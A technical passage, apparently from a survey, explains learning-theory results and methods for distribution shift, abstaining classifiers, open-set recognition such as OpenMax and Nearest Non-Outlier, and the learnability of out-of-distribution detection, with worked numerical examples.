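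Labels that flip between every pair of neighbours are contrived, and the paper says that adaptation often works in practice. The theorem is about the worst case. It implies that an engineer who relies on covariate shift is also relying on another assumption, for example that similar pictures usually have the same label, and that unlabelled pictures can't confirm that assumption. A small distance and a small λ together are enough for a guarantee, with or without covariate shift.

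### Reweighting can rescue one task and ruin its twin

The other theorem covers the case where λ is small but the distance is not. It came from two examples about reweighting the training data to resemble the deployment inputs.

Suppose the training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 have the label 0, and all others the label 1. The deployment inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training with thresholds puts the cut at 0.7, because that misclassifies only the last tenth of the training inputs. Everything in deployment then gets the label 0. Reweighting discards the training inputs below 0.9. The rest all have the label 1, so the cut moves to 1 and everything in deployment gets the label 1. The error in use depends entirely on labels the learner never sees:

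| | Error if deployment inputs have the label 1 | Error if they have the label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 0% |
| Training on reweighted data | 0% | 100% |

The second column violates the covariate shift assumption, because inputs above 0.9 have the label 1 in training and 0 in use. Ben-David and colleagues fix this in the proof of the theorem by alternating training and deployment points above 0.9, as in Example 6. No point then has two labels, and the learner still can't tell the two tasks apart.

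Reweighting reduces the distance to nearly zero in both tasks, as intended, but in the second task it also raises λ from 0.1 to 1. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that reweighting to reduce the distance can increase λ by any amount, and since λ is unobservable, the engineer would not notice.

One labelled deployment example would be enough here, because all the deployment inputs share a label, but real tasks need more. Redko and colleagues describe a result for learners that have some deployment labels and must decide how to weight them against the training data. Let A be the sum of ½ d, λ and the sampling allowance. Once the number of labelled deployment examples exceeds roughly the family's VC dimension divided by A², the learner does best to ignore the training data. For lines in a plane and A = 0.1, the threshold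 is about 300 examples.

### Buying a guarantee with unlabelled data

Later work accepts the impossibility theorems and looks for guarantees that require other concessions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) kept the covariate shift assumption and added strong assumptions about how the training and deployment distributions relate. They also assumed that a small family of classifiers contains one that makes no errors in deployment. They proved that, even under these assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

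They also found settings in which nearly that many examples are enough and most of them can be unlabelled deployment inputs. The number of labelled training examples needed then drops to what ordinary learning theory requires for the family's VC dimension. This is useful when unlabelled data are easy to collect and there are few possible inputs, such as answers to a short questionnaire. It helps little with photographs, since even a 100-by-100 picture made of black or white dots has 2^10,000 possible values.

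### Learners that may abstain

A learner that can decline to answer doesn't have to guess about regions it has never seen. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first guarantees of this kind for every family of finite VC dimension, with no restriction on P or Q. Their learner outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. With high probability,

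(share of inputs from P that it rejects) + (share of inputs from Q that it accepts and gets wrong) ≤ ε

A simple case shows how unlabelled inputs help. Suppose the label is "yes" inside some unknown interval on a line and "no" outside it, and every training example is a "no". The interval must then lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples. If a learner rejects all inputs in any gap that holds more than k deployment inputs, and answers "no" everywhere else, it makes at most k errors.

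Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the family for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which c and h disagree and go back to step 2. If not, stop.

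Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true labelling rule belongs to the family, so it agrees with h on the training examples. When the search stops, h accepts and mislabels at most a share ε of the deployment inputs. Otherwise the true rule would qualify as c, and the search would continue. The algorithm also never rejects training examples, so it rarely rejects new inputs that resemble them.

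The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows h picks the deployment inputs, as long as the learner sees the whole batch before deciding what to reject. For example, if a spammer finds one message that gets through and sends it thousands of times, the copies form the kind of cluster that the learner looks for in step 2.

Assuming that the true rule is in the family sets λ to zero in the earlier bound, and abstaining removes the need for a small distance. Example 6 violates this assumption because no threshold fits both sets of points. If h labels everything 0, any threshold that agrees with it in training differs from it on at most one deployment point in 100. For any ε above 1%, Rejectron would therefore stop at once, reject nothing and get every deployment point wrong.

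The method also needs a lot of data. With a VC dimension of three and 10,000 examples from each distribution, the theorem limits errors to 32% and rejections of familiar inputs to 16%. With a million from each, the limits are 3.7% and 1.9%. Cutting the limits to a tenth takes about 100 times as many examples, compared with about ten times when P and Q are the same. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this slower rate is unavoidable for some families. Noise weakens the guarantee further. If the best rule in the family has an error of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections total less than the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

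There is also no limit on how many deployment inputs the learner rejects. If P and Q don't overlap, it may reject all of them. In a handwriting test, a version trained on lower-case letters and used on both cases rejected mostly capitals, even though a capital A should get the same label as a lower-case one. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven rejections can themselves cause harm. Commercial systems that guess gender from photographs have been much less accurate on dark-skinned faces, and a system that rejected those faces would be little better. For such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more varied training data or not using machine learning.

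### Learners that test the whole deployment set

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled data, and no fast method of doing this is known for many simple families of classifiers. The distance in the original bound is also hard to compute. According to *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), every known algorithm for computing it takes exponential time even for halfspaces, which generalise straight-line classifiers to inputs with many features.

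They therefore proposed a learner that either outputs a classifier or rejects the entire deployment set. It must meet two conditions with high probability. If it outputs a classifier, the classifier's error on deployment data must be at most ε, or a constant times λ plus ε when no classifier in the family is perfect. If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it must not reject.

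Their main test computes the average of each feature, and of each product of up to k features, over the deployment inputs. The learner rejects if any average is far from its value under the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on averages of products of features. If those averages match up to degree 2k, two polynomials that nearly agree in training also nearly agree in deployment. The guarantee also requires that polynomials closely approximate the family's classifiers from above and below.

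The work required rises steeply with the degree. With 100 features, there are 5,151 averages up to degree 2 and about 4.6 million up to degree 4. For some families, no method that meets the two conditions is practical. Ordinary learning of convex regions takes time that grows roughly like 2 to the power √n for n features, while a learner that meets the two conditions needs time exponential in n.

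Klivans and colleagues make no assumptions about deployment, but they need strong ones about training. Their fast algorithms require training inputs to follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian (the bell curve in many dimensions), and photographs do not. The conditions also allow a learner to reject a harmless shift, since the only inputs it must accept are ones that haven't shifted at all. Some of their algorithms accept more than this, such as the one for halfspaces through the origin, which can accept any deployment distribution from a broad class of bell-like shapes. But when a classifier is rejected, the operator learns only that it has no guarantee and gets no replacement.

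### Results from 2026

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that when the training distribution can be anything, an efficient learner that can reject a whole deployment set yields an efficient learner that can reject individual inputs, even though rejecting a whole set seems a much cruder ability.

Suppose a learner accepts a set of m inputs from P but rejects a set of m deployment inputs from Q. If the inputs from P are replaced one at a time with inputs from Q, the chance of acceptance must fall, so at least one replacement lowers it by an amount of order 1/m. This gives a weak test of whether a single input came from P or Q. The algorithm combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions. It abstains in regions that contain almost only deployment inputs, and uses the learner's classifier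 in regions where the learner accepts. The remaining regions contain so few deployment inputs that any answer is acceptable.

Earlier work had shown that individual rejection is hard for halfspaces, so by this equivalence whole-set rejection must be hard for them too. An efficient method would also solve the decades-old open problem of learning rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or …" from random examples. Unless someone solves that problem, efficient learners need assumptions about the training distribution. Klivans and colleagues found one way around this for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the deployment set. This is easy if a formula or simulator supplies the labels. It would be harder with people, because an input constructed by an algorithm may not look like anything they recognize.

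Stavropoulos improved the guarantee itself in November 2026. The earlier limit on the error in use was λ plus the lowest training error in the family plus ε. If the best classifier has an error of 5% and nothing shifts, λ is 10% and the limit is 15%, three times what ordinary learning achieves. The new method looks for a classifier h that satisfies, for every f in the family,

(rate at which h and f disagree under Q) ≤ (error of f under P) + ε

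Checking this requires no deployment labels. Applying it to f*, the classifier that achieves λ, shows that h's error under Q is at most f*'s error under Q plus f*'s error under P plus ε, which equals λ + ε. In the example, the limit falls from 15% to 10%. However, h may have to choose some of its answers at random.

The guarantee still depends on the unobservable λ, and Klivans and colleagues had already proved in 2023 that no learner of this kind can avoid an error on the order of λ. Running time is also an obstacle. For halfspaces and Gaussian training inputs, Stavropoulos showed that the time needed is at least the number of features raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε squares this minimum. The result applies to a broad class of algorithms that includes gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.

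Stavropoulos's learner succeeds once it has somewhat more examples than the family can fit when the labels are random. Large neural networks fit random labels so easily that this guarantee is no more useful for them than the advance guarantees in the first section. For the networks that sort camera-trap pictures or read X-rays, a sample of labelled deployment data is still the only dependable check.

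## Why does a closed-world classifier mislabel new classes, and how can it reject them?

A classifier whose only classes are coyote and deer will label every wolf as one or the other, no matter how an engineer corrects it for data shift. It may also give the wrong label a probability close to 1, because of how it turns scores into probabilities.

### Confidence that grows with distance

For example, a classifier might have one feature and two classes, with training examples that average 0 for class 1 and 4 for class 2. It scores each class by minus half the squared distance from the input to the class mean, then applies the softmax function. An input at 20 scores −20²/2 = −200 for class 1 and −16²/2 = −128 for class 2, so the odds in favour of class 2 are e^(200 − 128) = e^72 to 1, or about 10³¹ to 1.

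An input at the mean of class 2 gets odds of only e^8 to 1, about 3,000 to 1. The classifier therefore gives far higher odds to an input that resembles neither class than to a perfect example of class 2. With the plain distances of the earlier example, the probability levelled off at 99.3%, but with squared distances the odds have no upper limit.

The cause is normalisation over the known classes. Suppose the two classes are equally common and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The softmax probabilities are then the ones Bayes' law gives:

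p(class 2 ∣ x) = p(x ∣ class 2) P(class 2) / [ p(x ∣ class 1) P(class 1) + p(x ∣ class 2) P(class 2) ]

At x = 20, the density p(x ∣ class) is about 10⁻⁵⁶ for class 2 and 10⁻⁸⁷ for class 1. These low densities are strong evidence that the input came from neither class, but the division keeps only their ratio.

The denominator should be the total probability of the input, summed over every class that could have produced it, so it is too small if a class is missing. For this reason, Bendale and Boult warn that one can't directly apply Bayes' law or the law of total probability in an open world. They add that the probabilities keep changing as the list of classes grows. In the example, an input at 6 has a probability of nearly 100% of belonging to class 2. Adding a class with its mean at 8 lowers that probability to 50%.

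Bayes' law becomes usable again if one assumes how common new classes are and where their members lie. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, make both assumptions for systems that compare an input, such as a face, with a gallery of known identities. They give unknown identities a fixed prior probability and spread them evenly over the feature space. (Their features lie on a sphere, which has a finite area. An even spread over an infinite line is impossible.)

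If new classes in the two-class example have a 10% prior and are spread evenly over a range of 100 units, the input at 20 is almost certainly new, while an input at 4 has only a 0.6% chance of being new. On the far side of class 2, "new" becomes the most likely answer 3.2 units from that class's mean. With a 50% prior, that distance falls to 2.4 units, and we can't tell from the training data which prior is right.

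### Open space

The difference between the two scores in the example is 4x − 8, so the classifier assigns every x above 2 to class 2. Any straight-line classifier divides the space like this, with no limit on how far a label extends. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with a line that separates dogs from frogs and birds. A raccoon that falls on the dogs' side gets the label "dog", however far it is from every dog in the training set.

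They call the space far from known data "open space", and define the open space risk of a class as

(volume of open space assigned to the class) / (total volume assigned to the class)

Both volumes are measured inside a large ball S around the data, since they could otherwise be infinite. Bendale and Boult define "far" by choosing a radius r. A point is in open space if it is more than r from every training example of a known class.

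Suppose the training examples of class 2 fill the interval from 3 to 5, r is 1, and S runs from −50 to 50. The classifier assigns class 2 the 48 units from 2 to 50. The 44 units beyond 6 are open space, so the risk is 44/48, or 92%. If S ran from −500 to 500, the risk would be 99%. Scheirer and colleagues show that the risk approaches 100% for any straight-line classifier as S grows.

They have no data on new classes, so they treat all labels as equally likely in open space and measure risk by volume. The risk grows with the amount of open space assigned to a class. They say other definitions are possible and might be more precise, but would need more assumptions.

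Open-set recognition then means finding the classifier f that minimises

open space risk of f + λ × training error of f

where the constant λ sets how much training errors count. Taken literally, the objective has a useless solution. A lookup table that recognises only exact copies of the training examples makes no training errors and claims no open space, but it would reject every new picture of a dog. Scheirer and colleagues therefore restrict the search to smooth functions, and their own method also has a penalty for regions that are too narrow.

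That method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that a class gets the slab between them instead of half the space. Geng and Chen (2018), in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, object that a slab is still infinite. With two features, it is an endless strip. If S cuts the strip off at a length of 200 units and all the training examples are near a 6-unit stretch of it, 97% of the strip inside S is open space. Scheirer and colleagues treat the risk of a slab as zero because it fills a vanishing share of S as S grows. But their definition divides by the volume assigned to the class, so the risk approaches 100%, as it does for half the space.

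### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a task is, based on the numbers of classes in training and testing and the number the system has to identify (the target classes):

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) )

If a camera-trap classifier is trained on 10 species, has to identify those 10 and is tested on 30, the openness is 1 − √(20/40), or 29%. If it were tested on only the 10 known species, the openness would be zero.

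The formula can give a negative number when a system has to identify only some of its training classes. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, give an example with 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, where the result is −5%. They replace the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which raises the result to 11%. The two versions give the same result when a system has to identify all its training classes, so which version a paper uses matters only when the system has to identify some of them.

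Both versions count classes and ignore how common or how unusual they are. Twenty new species that make up 0.1% of the pictures give the same openness as twenty that make up half. This matters because some methods set their rejection threshold at half the openness. Geng and Chen also point out that the openness of a real task is usually unknown. In the camera-trap example, the threshold would be 0.15, but if the site turned out to have 100 species, it should have been 0.29.

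### Thresholds and the older reject option

The simplest remedy is to reject an input if its highest softmax probability is below a threshold, such as 0.9. This old idea is called the reject option, and its standard form is Chow's rule. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and passing the input to a person has a loss of 0.1. The expected loss of answering is one minus the highest probability, so abstaining has the lower expected loss when that probability is below 0.9.

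Chow's rule is the best policy when all the classes are known and the probabilities are correct. In the two-class example, it rejects inputs between 1.45 and 2.55, where the two classes are hard to tell apart. It accepts the input at 20 and everything beyond it, so it doesn't limit open space risk.

A threshold on softmax probability catches some inputs from new classes, because a network gives some unfamiliar pictures a low probability for every class. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult found that thresholding helped, but that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get such low probabilities. With the nearest-mean classifier in their earlier work, a softmax threshold did about as badly as no threshold.

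Erlygin and colleagues extend Chow's rule to open-set decisions by including the probability that the input is new. Accepting an input as class 2 is wrong if the input is new or belongs to class 1, and rejecting it as new is wrong if it belongs to either known class. With the earlier 10% prior, an input at 2 has a 49% chance of belonging to each known class and a 2% chance of being new. Calling it class 2 has a 51% chance of being wrong and calling it new has a 98% chance, so the system should ask a person which known class it belongs to. At 20, calling the input new is almost certainly right.

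This calculation can fail on poor-quality images. If a photograph of a known person is badly blurred, its features may be far from those of everyone in the gallery, and the system then rejects it with complete confidence. Erlygin and colleagues add a penalty for rejected low-quality images, so that a human is more likely to check them.

### Scores that fall with distance

To limit open space risk, a score has to fall as the input moves away from the training data, and it must not be normalised over the known classes afterwards. Bendale and Boult's method, Nearest Non-Outlier, scores class i by

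1 − (distance from x to the mean of class i) / τ

where τ is a radius. (They also multiply by a positive constant, which doesn't affect which inputs the method rejects.) If no class has a positive score, the input is unknown. Otherwise it gets the class with the highest score.

With τ = 3, the input at 20 scores 1 − 20/3 = −5.7 for class 1 and 1 − 16/3 = −4.3 for class 2, so the method rejects it. An input at 5 scores 0.67 for class 2, and the method accepts it. The method now assigns only inputs between 2 and 7 to class 2. The part from 6 to 7 is open space, so the risk is 20%, down from 92%. Reducing τ to 2 lowers the risk to zero.

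Bendale and Boult prove that a suitable threshold can reduce the open space risk of such scores to any level, and that the same holds for sums of these scores if no weight is negative. They choose τ by treating some training classes as new and finding the value that best balances recognising the other classes with rejecting the new ones. In their tests the best value was about 5,000. Changing it by 20% made little difference, but a much smaller value made the method lose many correct answers.

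Bendale and Boult measure distance after a learned linear transformation that reduces the number of features, which weakens the guarantee. If the transformation keeps an animal's length but drops its colour, a bright green animal as long as a coyote is mapped close to the coyotes. They note that any remaining open space risk, measured in the original space, may grow exponentially with the number of dropped features.

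Fei and Liu get a bounded region for text by replacing a document's word counts with ten measures of its similarity to the centre of a class, then training a linear classifier on those measures. A cutoff on similarity to the centre corresponds to a ball around it in the original word-count space. This works best when the members of the class spread equally in all directions, which is a strong assumption for documents.

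A ratio of distances can also limit the region. *Beyond the Simplex* (Sharma and Mourya, 2026) analyses a score that divides the distance to the nearest class's prototype (a fixed point that represents the class) by the average distance to the other prototypes. The system accepts inputs whose ratio is at most a threshold θ. With prototypes at 0 and 4, an input at 20 has a ratio of 16/20 = 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects it. The same threshold rejects an input at 2, whose ratio is 1, so the score can be used to reject ambiguous inputs as well as novel ones. Sharma and Mourya prove that every accepted input lies within θA/(1 − θ) of a prototype, where A is that prototype's average distance to the others. Here the limit is 4 units, and the region for class 2, whose prototype is at 4, ends at 8.

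### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax applies the idea to a trained deep network. The network's last layer gives each known class a raw score, which softmax would normally turn into a probability. OpenMax uses the whole list of scores as a description of the picture. For example, a picture of a hammerhead shark should score high for "hammerhead", fairly high for other sharks and large fish, and low for "baseball".

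Before use, OpenMax needs a profile of each class:

1. Average the score lists of the training pictures that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those pictures is from its class average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that suits extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest for each class.

For a new picture, OpenMax then adjusts the scores:

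1. For each of the highest-scoring classes, use the fitted curve to find w, the probability that the picture is too far from the average to belong.
2. Take away a share of the class's score that depends on w, with smaller reductions for lower-ranked classes.
3. Give everything taken away to an extra class, "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the one for "unknown".
5. Reject the picture if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

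(The formula printed in the paper takes away less as the distance grows, which looks like a misprint.)

Suppose the raw scores are 10 for "hammerhead" and 2 for "baseball", and OpenMax adjusts only the top class. If w is 0.9, "hammerhead" keeps 1 point and "unknown" gets 9, which gives "unknown" a probability of 99.9%. If w is 0.1, "hammerhead" keeps 9 points and "unknown" gets 1, so "hammerhead" has a probability of 99.9%.

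OpenMax works best on "fooling images", which researchers generate to score high for one class even though people don't see that class in them. It works well on these because raising one score doesn't reproduce the rest of the class's profile. The network gave one such image a 98% probability of being a hammerhead, and OpenMax gave it 0%. A picture of an unfamiliar species of shark is harder to reject, because its profile may be close to the hammerhead's. Bendale and Boult keep the threshold in the last step partly for such cases. On 80,000 test images, 15,000 of them fooling images, OpenMax got 3,450 more right than the best softmax threshold did.

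Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk in the space of raw scores, but the proof doesn't cover distances between the pictures. If the network gives an unfamiliar object the same scores as a hammerhead, OpenMax can't tell them apart. Geng and colleagues add that OpenMax relies on the distance between an example and its class average, but ordinary training doesn't encourage the network to keep members of a class close to that average.

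### Training on "other" inputs

Engineers often have pictures that belong to none of the classes of interest and can train the network on them, a method usually called outlier exposure. The simplest version is to label these pictures "other", which is the background class in Costache and colleagues' grid. Another version trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes on these pictures, so that a threshold on the highest probability will later reject similar ones.

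A third version, which Sharma and Mourya analyse, works on distances. For each pair of a class member and an outside example, it adds a penalty to the training error:

max(0, m + (member's distance to prototype)² − (outside example's distance to prototype)²)

The penalty is zero once the outside example's squared distance exceeds the member's by at least the margin m. If m = 5, the member is at distance 1 and the outside example is at distance 2, the penalty is 5 + 1² − 2² = 2, so training pushes the outside example away and pulls the member in.

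None of these versions limits open space risk by itself, because the examples cover only the regions they come from. Scheirer and colleagues quote an earlier paper's remark that "each negative example is negative in its own way". If we add an "other" class with its mean at 10 to the two-class example, the input at 20 is correctly labeled "other". But an input at −20 is closest to the mean of class 1, and softmax favors class 1 over class 2 by odds of e^88 to 1.

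Some researchers generate the outside examples instead of collecting them. Geng and colleagues describe a method that uses a generative network to make images that resemble the known classes but belong to none of them, since these are where mistakes are most likely. An earlier method mixed known classes to produce artificial ones and then applied a version of OpenMax. It worked on handwritten digits but did not significantly improve results on natural images.

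| Method | What it rejects | Does it limit open space risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the highest softmax probability | inputs that could belong to several known classes | no |
| 1-vs-set machine | inputs outside a slab | no, if there is more than one feature |
| Nearest Non-Outlier | inputs far from every class mean | yes, in the transformed features |
| Ratio of distances | inputs far from every prototype, or between prototypes | yes, in the network's features |
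| OpenMax | inputs whose scores don't fit the profile of a class | yes, in the space of raw scores |
| Outlier exposure | inputs similar to the outside examples | no, unless combined with a score that falls with distance |

### How much is the guarantee worth?

A classifier can easily reduce open space risk to zero by rejecting nearly everything. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that a classifier with a zero-risk threshold may have little or no ability to generalise. If the members of class 2 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, Nearest Non-Outlier rejects 0.3% of them with a radius of 3 and 32% with a radius of 1.

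The radius is harder to choose when there are more features. With 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical member of a class is about 10 units from the class mean. A radius of 3 would reject practically every member, and a radius of about 11.7 is needed to accept 99% of them.

The risk depends heavily on where one draws the line between near and far. In the one-feature example, Nearest Non-Outlier with τ = 3 has a risk of 20% if r is 1 and zero if r is 2. Fei and Liu instead define open space as everything beyond a set radius from the centre of the class. Suppose that radius is 10 and a classifier accepts inputs up to 11 units away. With one feature, 9% of the accepted region is open space. With 100 features, the share is 1 − (10/11)^100, or 99.99%, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. A small change in the radius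 can therefore move the risk from zero to nearly 100% while hardly changing which pictures the classifier accepts.

Open space risk also doesn't measure how often a classifier is wrong. A classifier may label a vast open space without making any errors there, because no input ever appears in it. Even with zero risk, it may accept every wolf, because wolves look so much like coyotes that their pictures fall within r of the training examples. Sharma and Mourya prove that, for their ratio score, the share of new inputs the system accepts falls exponentially as the number of features grows. Their proof assumes that the features of new inputs point in random directions, whereas a wolf's features are more likely to point towards "coyote".

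Their experiments on small photographs and medical images suggest that such a guarantee is a poor predictor of performance. The ratio score, whose accepted region is provably bounded, usually did worse than scores based on nearest neighbours or on the network's raw outputs, even though a threshold on the highest raw output need not limit open space at all. Terrance Boult, who worked on the 1-vs-set machine, Nearest Non-Outlier and OpenMax, came to a similar view. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) write that many open-set algorithms provably limit the risk from unknown classes, but that current techniques are still "genuinely insufficient" for handling unknown inputs, especially in deep networks.

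## Can new classes be detected reliably and told apart from shifted known ones?

A rule that rejects everything far from the training data limits the region in which a classifier assigns known labels, but how many new classes it detects depends on where those classes lie, and the training data contain no examples of them.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose each input has one feature, inputs from known classes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half of all inputs during deployment belong to new classes. In world A, the new inputs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, as when some coyotes look just like wolves. In world B, they lie between 2 and 3. A learner that sees only known classes gets the same training data in both worlds.

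In world B, accepting everything from 0 to 1 and rejecting the rest makes no errors. In world A, new inputs are twice as common as known ones above 0.5, so the best rule rejects everything there and gets 25% of all inputs wrong. If a learner rejects a share q of the stretch from 0.5 to 1, its error exceeds the best possible by 25(1 − q) percentage points in world A and by 25q points in world B. The two excesses add up to 25 points, so in at least one world the learner is at least 12.5 points worse than the best rule, however many training examples it has.

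Even a learner that knew where the new inputs lie would need to know how common they are to decide which inputs to reject. In world A, rejecting inputs above 0.5 lowers the error only if new inputs make up more than a third of the total, and examples of known classes contain no information about that share.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, turned such arguments into theorems. They call detection learnable if one algorithm, given enough examples of the known classes, gets as close as desired to the lowest error in a chosen family of classifiers. The same number of examples has to be enough for every allowed combination of known and new distributions. They proved that this requires, for every share α of new inputs,

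lowest total error = (1 − α) × (lowest error on known inputs) + α × (lowest error on new inputs)

so one classifier has to be about as good on known inputs, and on new ones, as the best specialist for each. World A violates the condition. Accepting everything makes no errors on known inputs and rejecting everything makes none on new inputs, so the right-hand side is zero, but the lowest total error is 25%. If the allowed distributions include every possible overlap, detection is not learnable for any family that can both accept and reject. Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for AUC, here the chance that a random known input looks more familiar to the detector than a random new one.

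### When known and new inputs never overlap

Ruling out overlap removes world A, but detection can still fail. Any finite sample leaves gaps between the training examples, and a gap may contain known inputs that the sample missed or inputs from a new class. Fang and colleagues showed that detection can remain unlearnable even for families of finite VC dimension, which is enough for ordinary learning. For fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

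If the number of possible inputs is finite, a learner can accept those it has seen and reject the rest. The share of inputs from known classes that it wrongly rejects is, on average, at most k/(en), where k is the number of possible inputs, n is the number of training examples and e ≈ 2.72. For a questionnaire with ten yes-or-no questions and 10,000 examples, that is under 4%. The number of possible digital photographs is also finite, but far too large for this method to help.

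More useful results need further restrictions. If the known classes can have only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of those distributions, a single classifier is nearly the best both on the known inputs and on every distribution of new-class inputs that might accompany them. This condition is plausible if the known classes are animals and the new ones can only be vehicles, but less so if the new ones may include other animals. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

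Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, replied that this definition asks for too much. It demands uniform learnability, meaning a number of examples, fixed in advance, that is enough in every allowed world. Non-uniform learnability only requires the learner to stop eventually with a good classifier. For this weaker aim, several of the negative results become positive:

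| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable without a fixed number of examples? | Learnable with a fixed number? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| a gap wider than τ separates known and new inputs | yes | yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| the density of known inputs, or of new ones, changes gradually | yes | yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
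| known inputs fill a region without holes or dents | no, with two or more features | no |
| the same, and known inputs have a density | yes | no |

The learner accepts an input as known only if its assumptions and the training examples rule out that the input is new. For example, if the gap between known and new classes is wider than τ, the learner accepts every input within τ of a training example. It then never accepts a new input, but it may reject some known ones. It can estimate the share of known inputs it rejects from fresh examples of the known classes, and keep collecting data until that share is small enough.

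If all known inputs lie on a line segment 100τ long, the segment can be divided into 100 pieces of length τ, and one example in a piece is enough for the learner to accept the whole piece. With 10,000 examples, the learner wrongly rejects at most about 0.4% of known inputs on average. With ten features, each ranging over 10τ, the same argument needs about 10¹⁵ pieces, and 10,000 examples guarantee nothing. If the region has no size limit, no single number of examples is enough for every case. Non-uniform learnability therefore gives no guarantee to an engineer whose training set is already fixed.

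Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that the absence of overlap alone is not enough even for non-uniform learning. They suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as gaps between classes. Only testing can show whether a particular network's features have a gap between wolves and coyotes.

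### Does a better classifier make a better detector?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested three methods on the usual small open-set benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUC. They then improved the simplest method, a threshold on the highest softmax probability, just by training the classifier better. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 new ones, longer training, more varied alterations of the pictures and softened labels raised the AUC from the published 0.577 to 0.827, above the 0.793 of the best specialised method.

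Replacing the softmax probability with the network's highest raw score helped slightly more. When Vaze and colleagues gave a leading specialised method the same improved training, its average AUC over six benchmarks was almost the same as the simple method's. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may therefore have come from better training, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found for domain generalisation.

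Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. More accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low probabilities should be a more reliable sign that something is wrong. But calibration on known classes doesn't constrain the probabilities a classifier gives when it sees a new class, so one that is perfectly calibrated on coyotes and deer can still give a wolf a probability near 100% of being a coyote.

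*ICONIC-444* (2026), which describes a dataset of 3.1 million images, supports another explanation. It cites work showing that detection depends largely on telling new inputs apart from known ones that the classifier gets wrong. A more accurate classifier makes fewer such errors, so fewer known inputs are hard to separate from new ones. In the paper's own tests, less training data lowered both accuracy and detection, and detection fell more steeply for new classes related to the known ones.

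The correlation between accuracy and detection is weaker on larger tasks. Vaze and colleagues tested models of many designs trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found a correlation of 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2021 paper, reports a positive relation on small datasets but an inverse one on large ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) covers 56 models and finds that detection performance, averaged over many methods, first rises with accuracy and then falls.

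The fall seems to come from training techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images. These compress the features and narrow the range of the highest raw scores, so known and new inputs overlap more. Training a weak classifier better is therefore a good way to improve detection, but the more accurate of two strong classifiers may not be better at detecting new classes.

### Easy and hard new classes

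The openness measure from the previous section counts classes, but the number of new classes has little effect on performance. When Vaze and colleagues increased it from 1,000 to 10,000, performance fell by only about 0.6 points. Switching to new classes more similar to the known ones lowered performance by 5 to 6 points.

Their Semantic Shift Benchmark therefore groups new classes by how similar they are to known ones. For ImageNet, it measures how far apart two classes are in the dataset's category tree, where "elephant" is under "mammal" and "mammal" is under "vertebrate". For birds, it compares 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour. A hard new species shares most of these attributes with some known species.

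Wang and colleagues tested a standard network, ResNet-50, on the benchmark, using its highest raw score to detect new classes. They also tried outlier exposure, with photographs of places as the outside pictures:

| Known classes | AUC, easy new classes | AUC, hard new classes | With outlier exposure, easy | With outlier exposure, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
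| Birds | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Cars | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
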